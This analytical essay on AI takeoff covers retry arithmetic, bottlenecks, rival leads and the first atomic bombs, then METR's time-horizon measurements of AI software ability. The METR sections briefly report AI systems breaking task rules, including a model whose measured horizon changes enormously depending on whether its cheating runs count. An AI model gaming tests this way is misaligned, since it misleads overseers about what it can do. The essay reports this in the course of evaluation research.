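So far each step has had only one attempt. If the system notices when a step has failed and can try it up to three times, a step that succeeds 80 percent of the time on one attempt succeeds 99.2 percent of the time (1 − 0.2³). The chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 1 percent to 85 percent. This takes little extra work, because the average is only 1.24 attempts per step. An AI that is mediocre at each step but can easily retry can therefore outperform a much better AI that gets only one attempt.

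Retrying works well in software because tests reveal failures quickly, another attempt takes little effort, and a programmer can restore the last working version. Physical work often lacks at least one of these advantages, and the calculation shows how much each one matters.

The first is noticing the failure. If the system notices only nine in ten of its failures, the chance of finishing the task with three attempts per step is 54 percent instead of 85 percent. If it notices half, the chance is 9 percent. Allowing more attempts hardly helps, because the system doesn't retry a step it believes has succeeded. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that agents of the time still struggled in environments without clear feedback. In a laboratory or a factory, feedback can take days, and a flaw may show up only when someone uses the product.

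*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a person who could always recognise the right answer among the 15 would have had an almost perfect score. The majority's answer was right on only 84.3 percent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

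Retries also help much less when they fail for the same reason as the first attempt. Suppose the system cannot do one step in ten, and succeeds at each of the others eight times in nine. It still gets 80 percent of steps right at the first attempt, but three attempts per step raise its chance of finishing all 20 to only 12 percent.

AI systems do tend to repeat their failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at sets of runs in which the same AI attempted the same task several times. If only a task's length determined the chance of success, every run would have succeeded or every run would have failed in about 60 percent of these sets. This happened in 83 percent of them. So an agent that has failed a task once will probably fail it again, and an agent that has completed a task once is more likely to complete it again than its average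 score suggests.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, for each of 128 maths problems, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The average over all the problems fell much more slowly, because the model had only a tiny chance of solving some of them on any one attempt. A problem that a system solves once in a thousand attempts needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of success. If a project requires solving all the problems, the hardest one takes most of the effort.

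Retrying with different systems helps less than it would if their failures were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same program so that their mistakes might cancel out. AI agents wrote 48 programs, which failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The shared mistakes came largely from a few weaknesses in the specification. A majority vote among the programs still reduced failures considerably.

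Correcting errors at each step can make very long tasks feasible under the right conditions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that errs once in a hundred moves would normally fail within the first few hundred. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, which could not see earlier mistakes, and sampled answers until one led the others by a fixed number of votes.

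If each answer is right with probability p and an answer must lead by k votes to win, the winning answer is right with probability p^k/(p^k + (1−p)^k). With p at 99 percent and k at four, a wrong answer wins about once in a hundred million moves, so an attempt at the whole puzzle succeeds about 99 percent of the time. The calculation assumes the repeated answers are independent and no wrong answer is likelier than the right one. The researchers also had a clear way to divide the task into small steps before they began, and finding one is often the hard part of a real project.

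Software's remaining advantage is that a failure does not destroy earlier progress. If a system succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at a step and keeps its progress after failures, it needs 25 attempts on average to complete 20 steps. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs about 430. Some physical processes work this way. For example, contamination late in a chemical synthesis can ruin the whole batch. If there is only enough material for three batches and failed steps cannot be repaired, the chance of completing even one batch is about 3 percent.

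The division between software and physical work is therefore only a rough guide to what matters, which is whether someone can notice a failure quickly and try again without losing earlier progress or running out of material. A factory that makes thousands of cheap parts can test them and throw away the bad ones, much as a programmer discards a failed version. But a program that sends money to the wrong account may make a mistake that nobody can reverse.

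### How one slow part limits the whole

Even when a project is certain to succeed, the parts that AI has not sped up may limit how fast the project runs. The standard formula is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 in work on computers with many processors. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1−f) + f/s) times as fast. Suppose AI does 95 percent of a project's work. If it works ten times as fast as people did, the project runs 6.9 times as fast, and if it works a hundred times as fast, the project runs about 17 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the project can never run more than 20 times as fast, because people still need the original time for their 5 percent.

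If AI works a thousand times as fast as people, a project goes about 10 times as fast when AI does 90 percent of the work, 20 times at 95 percent, and 91 times at 99 percent. When AI does all the work, the project goes 1,000 times as fast. Both sides in the takeoff debate can find support here, because AI doing 99 percent of the work already has a huge effect, yet removing the last 1 percent of human work multiplies the speed by eleven.

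Which of these matters more depends on how the remaining human share disappears. While AI's own time is negligible, the speed-up doubles each time the human share halves. If the share falls from 8 percent to 4, 2 and 1 percent at a steady pace, the acceleration is smooth. If it stays at 5 percent for years because AI cannot do one step, and then goes to zero, the speed-up jumps from less than 20 times to 1,000 times.

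Amdahl's law assumes that the project needs the same mix of work as before. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. If a machine with 100 processors spends 95 percent of its time on work they can all share, it does about 95 times as much work as one processor would in the same total time. Researchers with very fast AI might likewise run far more simulations for each physical experiment. This helps only if the extra simulations can make up for experiments nobody has time to do.

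Economists describe how easily one input makes up for another by the elasticity of substitution. The usual formula combines an abundant input A and a scarce input B into output Y:

Y = (f·A^r + (1−f)·B^r)^(1/r)

Here f is the weight of the abundant input, and the elasticity is 1/(1−r). If the elasticity is infinite (r = 1), output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and more of A can always replace B. If it is zero, output equals the smaller input, so adding more of the larger one has no effect. The table shows how output grows as A rises from 1, with B fixed at 1 and both inputs weighted equally.

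| Elasticity of substitution | Output when A is 100 | Output as A grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weakest link) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |
| Infinite (simple sum) | 50.5 | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Any elasticity below 1 implies a limit, and going from 0.5 to 0.8 raises that limit from 2 to 16. Growth models of takeoff therefore depend heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to know in advance because the amounts of each input that economists have observed vary far less than a hundredfold.

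Kremer's O-ring model applies the same reasoning to quality, which it measures from 0 to 1 and multiplies across tasks. Nineteen perfect tasks and one of quality 0.5 therefore give half the possible output. Raising the twentieth task from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 7 percent of the maximum output if the other nineteen are at 0.9, and 40 percent if they are at 0.99.

Because of this multiplication, steady improvement in machines can lead to sudden adoption in Gans and Goldfarb's model, where a worker who gives up one task has more time for the others. Suppose a worker divides the day equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. Output is the product of the four qualities and starts at 1. A machine that takes over one task costs 2 to install.

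When the machine's quality is about 12 percent better than the worker's on each task, one machine raises output to about 2.65, a gain of 1.65 that does not cover the cost. Two machines give the worker twice as much time for each of the two remaining tasks, which doubles the quality of both. Output rises to 5, and the gain of 4 just covers the cost. So the firm buys no machines while their quality slowly improves, then buys two at once, and output increases fivefold. The worker is still essential, since automating a third task would not cover its cost. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the machines make the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable.

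### How long leads last

The remaining arithmetic concerns rivals. Suppose a project has k requirements, and a team works on all of them at once. The time each one takes is random, independent of the others, and exponentially distributed with an average of one year. The chance of meeting any unfinished requirement in the next month is then the same however long the team has been trying, which is a reasonable description of a search for an idea.

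With ten requirements outstanding, the team has ten chances of a success, so it meets the first after a tenth of a year on average. It then has nine chances, and the next success takes a ninth of a year on average. The expected time to finish is therefore 1/10 + 1/9 + ... + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.9 years. This sum is the harmonic number H₁₀, and for k requirements the expected time is H_k. A team that has met nine of its ten requirements still has a year to go on average, about a third of the expected total, even though the last requirement was no harder than the others at the start.

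Suppose a second team works on the same project, independently and at the same pace. The later team finishes when all 2k requirements are met, which takes H_2k years on average. The two finishing times add up to 2H_k on average, so the earlier team finishes after 2H_k − H_2k. The expected lead is the difference, 2(H_2k − H_k). This is 1 year for a project with one requirement and 1.34 years for one with ten. It never exceeds 1.39 years (2 ln 2), however many requirements there are.

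A long list of requirements thus makes the project take longer but barely affects the lead, which depends mainly on the last few requirements to be met. The loser is usually close when the winner finishes. For a team picked in advance, each requirement has a one-in-eleven chance of taking longer than all ten of its rival's. This can happen only if that team loses, which it does half the time, so each of a loser's requirements has a two-in-eleven chance of being unmet when the winner finishes. On average, the losing team still lacks 1.8 of its ten requirements at that point, so it has met 82 percent of them but is more than a year behind.

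Leads also vary widely around the average. For a project with many requirements, half of all leads are shorter than 1.1 years, and one in ten is longer than 2.9 years. Leads are shorter when there are more competitors. With five equal teams, the expected gap between the first and the second is three months for a project with one requirement and about seven months for a project with very many.

These figures change a great deal if the requirements differ or are not independent. The table gives the averages for several cases. Each requirement still takes a year unless otherwise noted.

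| Project | Time for one team to finish (years) | Lead between two teams (years) |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten requirements, all separate | 2.9 | 1.34 |
| Ten, of which both teams receive five at the same time | 2.9 | 0.78 |
| Ten, of which both teams receive nine at the same time | 2.9 | 0.18 |
| Ten that each team must meet in order | 10 | 3.5 |
| Ten, one of which takes ten years on average | 10.4 | 9.4 |
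| The same, but both teams receive the slow one at the same time | 10.4 | 0.36 |

Rivals share a requirement when they depend on the same event, such as a published discovery or a new chip that anyone can buy. If r of each team's k requirements are not shared, the formula for the expected lead becomes 2(H_(k+r) − H_k). With nine of ten requirements shared, the expected lead is only about two months. Copying also shortens the lead, since a rival that learns how the winner met the last requirement no longer has to find the method itself.

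One very slow requirement has the opposite effect if each team must meet it separately. The other nine hardly matter, and the lead lasts about as long as the slow one takes. But if both teams are waiting for the same slow requirement, the lead falls from more than nine years to about four months. Knowing which requirement is slowest, and whether rivals can get it from the same place, is therefore more useful for predicting a lead than knowing how many requirements each team has met.

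If every requirement is met ten times as fast, the expected lead is a tenth as long, which agrees with Kokotajlo's correction about leads during a takeoff. The formulas are less suitable for construction, because a half-built factory is closer to completion than one that nobody has started. If both teams need a plant that takes exactly three years to build, and everything else is ready, the lead is the time between their start dates.

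## The first atomic bombs

People who expect sudden change cite the atomic bomb more often than any other physical invention. Grace notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that the best explosive in 1940 was less than twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Building the bomb required enormous factories as well as new physics. Historians have good records of the project, so they can say fairly exactly which requirement was met last, how useful the work was before it was finished, and why the next country took four more years to build a bomb.

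### What the bomb required

A country that wanted an atomic bomb had to meet four broad requirements. It had to sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. It had to produce enough fissile material, either uranium enriched in the rare form uranium-235 or plutonium, an artificial element that forms in reactors. It had to assemble this material so that it exploded, and it needed an aircraft to carry the weapon. The task was conjunctive, meaning that a country had to meet every requirement, and a better aircraft could not make up for a lack of fissile material. But plutonium could replace enriched uranium, and the United States pursued both because it did not know which would work.

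*The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012) gives the main dates. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom in December 1938. The American government paid for a little research after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but it committed to a full-scale project only in 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, four years after the discovery of fission. The first bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test, two years and seven months after the reactor first ran.

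Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on producing fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. The uranium works at Oak Ridge in Tennessee took 63 percent of it, the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state took 21 percent, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 percent. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that about 80 percent of the total paid for the plants that produced fissile material, and that nearly three-quarters went on construction rather than operation. Adapting 46 bombers and training their crews cost less than half a percent of what the rest of the project cost. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

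The dates also show that fissile material took the longest to obtain. According to the Department of Energy, work at Hanford began in mid-1943, its first reactor started in late September 1944, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium from there in early February 1945. For the uranium bomb, material was clearly the last requirement met. Los Alamos was confident enough in the design to skip a full test, and the air force dropped the bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the last shipment of uranium left Oak Ridge.

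The plutonium bomb was a closer race between producing the material and designing the weapon. The simple assembly method that worked for uranium did not work for plutonium, so the laboratory had to develop and test a little-known alternative. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025) reconstructs the deliveries from old graphs. By its figures, Los Alamos had received about as much plutonium by the end of May 1945 as the Trinity test used, so the last six weeks were spent turning it into a working device.

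The project would have taken much longer if its leaders had met the requirements one at a time. In November 1942, before Fermi's reactor had run, they decided to skip pilot plants and go from research to industrial production, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, did build one trial reactor in Tennessee, but he also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven processes. When each attempt takes years, the only way to make several quickly is to make them at the same time, and only a rich country could pay for that.

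Most of the knowledge needed for a bomb was of little use to Germany without the factories. German scientists made mistakes and were behind on several points, but Wellerstein argues that their understanding was not far from what a bomb required. Germany never came near industrial production. The historian David Holloway cites an estimate in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people. The American project employed 130,000 at its peak.

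### What the unfinished bomb was worth

A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction, and half of one produces no explosion. According to Wellerstein's figures, Oak Ridge had shipped 5 percent of the enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb by late October 1944, 41 percent by early March 1945, 70 percent by late May and 100 percent by 17 July. Anyone with access to the shipping records could have plotted these shares and estimated the completion date to within a month or two. But the United States could not have destroyed a city with this uranium until the shipments were complete, when it had enough to destroy one.

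So the bomb fits Yudkowsky's picture of a nearly complete system that does almost nothing. In his own example, Fermi's reactor, the almost-critical pile of uranium and graphite existed only shortly before the critical one, but the physicists had expected the result for months. Samuel Allison, who worked on the project, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* that by May 1942 they had built an assembly too small to sustain a reaction. It multiplied neutrons well enough to convince them that more of the same material would sustain one. They spent most of the next seven months waiting for industry to supply it.

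Near the end, Fermi's team could predict to within one layer of bricks when the reactor would be able to sustain a chain reaction. Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, reached that layer the evening before the demonstration. He could have withdrawn the control rods and become the first person to start a chain reaction, but he stopped, as he had agreed with Fermi. When Fermi started the reaction the next day, the reactor produced about half a watt, which the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes as barely enough for a small light bulb. Crossing the threshold made no immediate difference to the war, and the first full-size reactor, at Hanford, did not start until almost 22 months later.

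These intermediate results did help persuade governments to pay for the next step. A British committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible within a few years. According to Holloway, the report led Churchill to approve a British project, and Roosevelt approved further American work that October after hearing its conclusions. As in Kremer's model, meeting each requirement made the rest more worth paying for. But governments kept the results secret, so only insiders could see the progress. A threshold that specialists can predict to the day may still surprise everyone else. When the United States announced the bombings, most Americans were astonished to learn that a project comparable in size to the car industry had existed.

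### How unusual the jump was

AI Impacts included the bomb in a study of how often technology moves in sudden jumps, which covered 38 historical trends. It measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a measure of performance was 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. It should now be 610, so a value of 800 is 190 units ahead, or 95 years early. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts a jump of ten years or more as substantial and one of a hundred years or more as large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

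Twenty of the 38 trends contained a substantial jump, and twelve contained one that was both large and robust. Ten events, including nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and an Egyptian pyramid, accounted for all of the large and robust jumps. The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably well below twelve in 38. Several famous inventions produced no jump on the measures the researchers tried. Penicillin did not sharply change the trend in American deaths from syphilis, and the ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018.

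*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for all other measures. The steamship Great Eastern, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. This pattern fits Christiano's claim that measures nobody is optimising change more abruptly, but Grace listed that idea among the questions still to check, and the sorting of measures into features and overall performance was loose.

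The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but they may not have been ahead on cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that in 1946 another bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 prices, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. Including the cost of developing the bomb raises the first figure to $111,000 a ton.

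The evidence for this comparison is weak. The price of an atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before take-off, whether he knew what his bomb had cost. The TNT figure leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. Neither figure includes aircraft and crews, which matters because one bomber could now do what had taken a large fleet. Even so, the estimate helps explain why the first bombs did not immediately change what the United States could afford to do, since each one was expensive.

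The first atomic bombs were a jump in explosive power mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between for engineers to use. The need for a critical mass also ruled out starting with a weak atomic bomb, but Grace argues that this explains very little of the jump. Fission had been discovered less than seven years before the first explosion, so even if atomic weapons had become stronger gradually over that whole period, explosives would still have advanced by about a thousand years' worth of ordinary progress every year. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of this energy gap in AI. The threshold in Fermi's pile, which Yudkowsky compared with self-improving AI, is a separate matter.

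Grace's later list of possible causes adds two that are more relevant to AI. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, so nobody had spent decades building worse versions. Spending on explosives research must also have risen very steeply. Christiano's argument for gradual change depends on long effort and heavy earlier investment, which AI has now but fission lacked in 1938.

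The Atlantic flight of 1919 is a better example of a jump that came from meeting a last requirement. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could also fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have forecast that jump, because a missile must be extremely fast to cross an ocean.

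A jump may also be the start of a faster trend. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and a change coincided with a jump in 14 of those. Explosives kept improving very quickly after 1945, and by 1960 the best was five million times as powerful as TNT.

### The Soviet bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collects American forecasts of how long this would last, almost all of which were too long. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that another country would need about five years. Groves gave several estimates in 1945, the longest being 15 to 20 years. CIA analysts began with a range of 1950 to 1953 and moved towards the later date with further study, so their forecasts became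 "more precise but less accurate".

Groves was wrong, though he knew that the physics was not the hard part. He also knew from secret information that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He expected this shortage and the ruined state of Soviet industry to hold the Soviet Union back, and Gordin confirms that they delayed it most. But uranium had seemed rare mainly because few people had looked for it. Soviet prospectors found large deposits in occupied Germany in 1946. Stalin was also willing to starve the civilian economy to pay for the project, which by 1951 involved over 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. People who control a scarce input can mistake it for a permanent bottleneck when it is scarce only because few people had needed it before.

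Soviet spies supplied a great deal of information, but for years it had little effect. Holloway recounts that the British report of 1941 reached Moscow that October and officials did nothing with it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the United States was about to test its bomb. In May 1945 the project was still mostly laboratory work, with perhaps a thousand people. After Hiroshima, Stalin made it the country's top priority. Proof that a bomb worked seems to have changed Soviet plans more than the stolen knowledge of how to build one, although the end of the war in Europe had also made it easier to spare people and materials.

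The information was useful once the crash programme began. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies saved Soviet scientists about two years. Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without the information, but more slowly. They had already calculated how much material a bomb would need, starting from the same published paper by the physicist Rudolf Peierls that underlay the British work. Soviet investigators also found a hidden store of uranium oxide in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that it had saved a year in building their first reactor.

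The United States also published much of the physics. *The Manhattan Project and public communication* (2026) notes that the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, appeared within three days of the bombing of Nagasaki. Wellerstein explains that the report could discuss chain reactions freely because physicists around the world already understood them. The report left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants.

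This is what we would expect of rivals who share some of their requirements. Physicists in several countries had the main ideas at about the same time, so ideas contributed little to the lead. But each country had to obtain its own uranium and build its own plants. Gordin puts the American effort at three and a half years, and the Soviet crash programme took four. The monopoly lasted about four years because the Soviet Union began in earnest about three and a half years later and took half a year longer. Even with the help of spies and a successful example, the Soviet Union could not build its factories faster than the United States had. Gordin adds that no country since has made a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project.

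### Why the monopoly did not become domination

The United States alone had a weapon thousands of times as powerful as any other country's, but this did not give it a decisive strategic advantage, partly because it had very few bombs. By the end of the war it had built four and exploded three. By the end of its Pacific tests in the summer of 1946, it had built nine and had four left, according to a second-hand count that AI Impacts cites.

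Production was slow and unreliable. Wellerstein estimates that if the war had continued and only the uranium design had worked, the United States could have made about one bomb every two months. Plutonium came faster, and by late 1945 Hanford was producing enough for about three bombs a month. Its reactors then developed problems. Operators shut one down in March 1946 to preserve it, and by that autumn output had fallen by half. Over the whole US nuclear monopoly, Hanford could have made enough plutonium for about 160 bombs at the late 1945 rate, or fewer than 80 at the autumn 1946 rate. Wellerstein's figures imply that by mid-1946 Hanford had made enough plutonium for several times the nine bombs on record, so later stages of production had probably become the bottleneck.

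The advantage of a lead in a technology like this is limited by how much the leader can produce before the lead ends. The United States went from having no bombs to having one as soon as it met the last requirement, but its arsenal then grew gradually, as with any other manufactured product. Its four-year lead would have given it a much larger advantage if each bomb had been quick to make.

Dominating the world also required more than a working bomb. Bombs could destroy cities but not occupy them, and the United States was sending its soldiers home. According to Fehner and Gosling, the US government regarded the bomb mainly as a counterweight to the large Soviet army in Europe. In June 1946 it proposed to the United Nations an international authority to control atomic energy, and refused to give up its weapons without such controls. The Soviet Union wanted its own bomb and rejected the plan.

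American leaders did not try to use their full advantage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the West was not inclined to risk expansion during these years, let alone a preventive war. The Soviet government also tried to make the American monopoly look shorter than it was. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which Gordin interprets as an attempt to discourage an American attack. It is therefore hard to know whether a larger arsenal would have made the difference, because a government's willingness to start another war might have mattered more than whether it had a few dozen bombs or a thousand.

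This is weaker evidence about AI than about other physical technologies. If the last requirement for some dangerous ability were software, its developer could copy the finished product in minutes, and the only slow part of production would be getting the chips to run the copies. A developer that already had those chips would not need four years to build up an arsenal.

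## Software projects of growing length

Writing a large program is very different from building the first atomic bombs, because software is quick to test and easy to copy. But a software project still requires deciding what to build, writing the parts, making them work together and judging whether the result is what its users need. METR's time horizons, the best-known measure of AI progress in software, mostly cover writing the parts and making them work together, because METR writes the instructions for each task and a program scores the answer.

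### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that decides whether the answer is right.
2. It pays skilled people, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.
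3. It runs an AI system six times on each task. Staff look for runs in which the system broke the rules, which normally count as failures.
4. It fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent.

Nguyen and Fithian add that about four people typically attempted each task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29 percent of tasks that had no usable times.

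If p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task, the curve has the form

ln(p/(1−p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

where a and b are numbers that METR fits to each system's results. Under this formula, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put that model's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes. These two points imply that its odds fall by a third with each doubling. So it has an even chance of completing a task of nearly five hours, and a 40 percent chance at one of nearly ten.

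*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to puzzles that combine mathematics and programming, treats the formula as a convenient summary of the results. The formula doesn't come from a theory of how AI systems fail.

Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, warned in a post for METR (2026) that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do five hours of an experienced employee's work. METR's contractors began with little knowledge of the task, so someone who works on the same code every day might need much less time. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task either, because many people could split them up. METR looks for long tasks that people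 can't divide, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The table shows METR's estimates for some of the systems it has tested. METR has changed its set of tasks and its calculations several times, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| System | Released | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | First divided by second |
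|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Under 1 second | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |

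METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After adding more tasks, it estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that it would slow once companies used a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This pattern would resemble Christiano's account of AlphaGo, in which progress sped up because spending did.

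The 80 percent horizon grew less evenly. The forum user tdko noted that it was 20 minutes for the best systems of spring 2025 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. It was still 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. By this measure, there was little progress for most of 2025 and then a ninefold rise within about half a year. Overall, the horizon rose twelvefold in roughly a year, slightly faster than the recent pace of about tenfold a year.

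By then METR was running out of long enough tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that took eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, reports that within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. It says it is no longer very plausible that AI agents at the end of 2026 will still fail half of all 24-hour tasks.

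METR needs tasks that a system fails to locate the point where it fails half the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. Alexander Barry (METR, 2026) described a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent and cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if runs that broke the rules counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

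METR's data are good evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, but poor evidence about whether that growth is accelerating. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of growth curve to the data and found that they fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR had found in 2025 that steady exponential growth fitted better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but that analysis came before the fastest progress. *How to game the METR plot* also notes that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best systems of 2025 were. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could influence the result unintentionally by training its model on similar work.

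### The update of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but progress was weaker on tasks where success couldn't be checked automatically.

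One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, attributes the difference to training. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check millions of answers, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kind of test and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

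These results suggest that deciding well what to build will be among the last requirements of a software project that AI meets. A model can write the parts of an evaluation and make them work together, yet the evaluation can still be useless because it measures the wrong thing. Hong found something similar when the best models fell short of Epoch's standard for its own staff. The METR result is more informative than a test score in one respect, because the judges were the people who would have used the work. But judging work only as useful or not useful can hide improvement below the threshold, as exact-match scores did in the dispute over emergent abilities. Designs could improve steadily for a year without any being judged useful.

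Real work inside AI companies also seems harder than METR's tasks. Naam calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

### Whether success falls as the product rule predicts

If an AI has a constant chance of failure per hour of human work, as in Ord's original half-life analysis, its 50 percent horizon should be 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). In METR's estimates the ratio is larger for every model, and it is more than ten for the two most recent models in the table. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has an estimated 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80 percent horizon at 93 minutes, but METR's estimate is 27 minutes.

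A constant failure rate also underestimates success on longer tasks. It implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46 percent of internal research tasks of two to four hours and on 35 percent of those twice as long, rather than the 21 percent that squaring would give. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate predicts.

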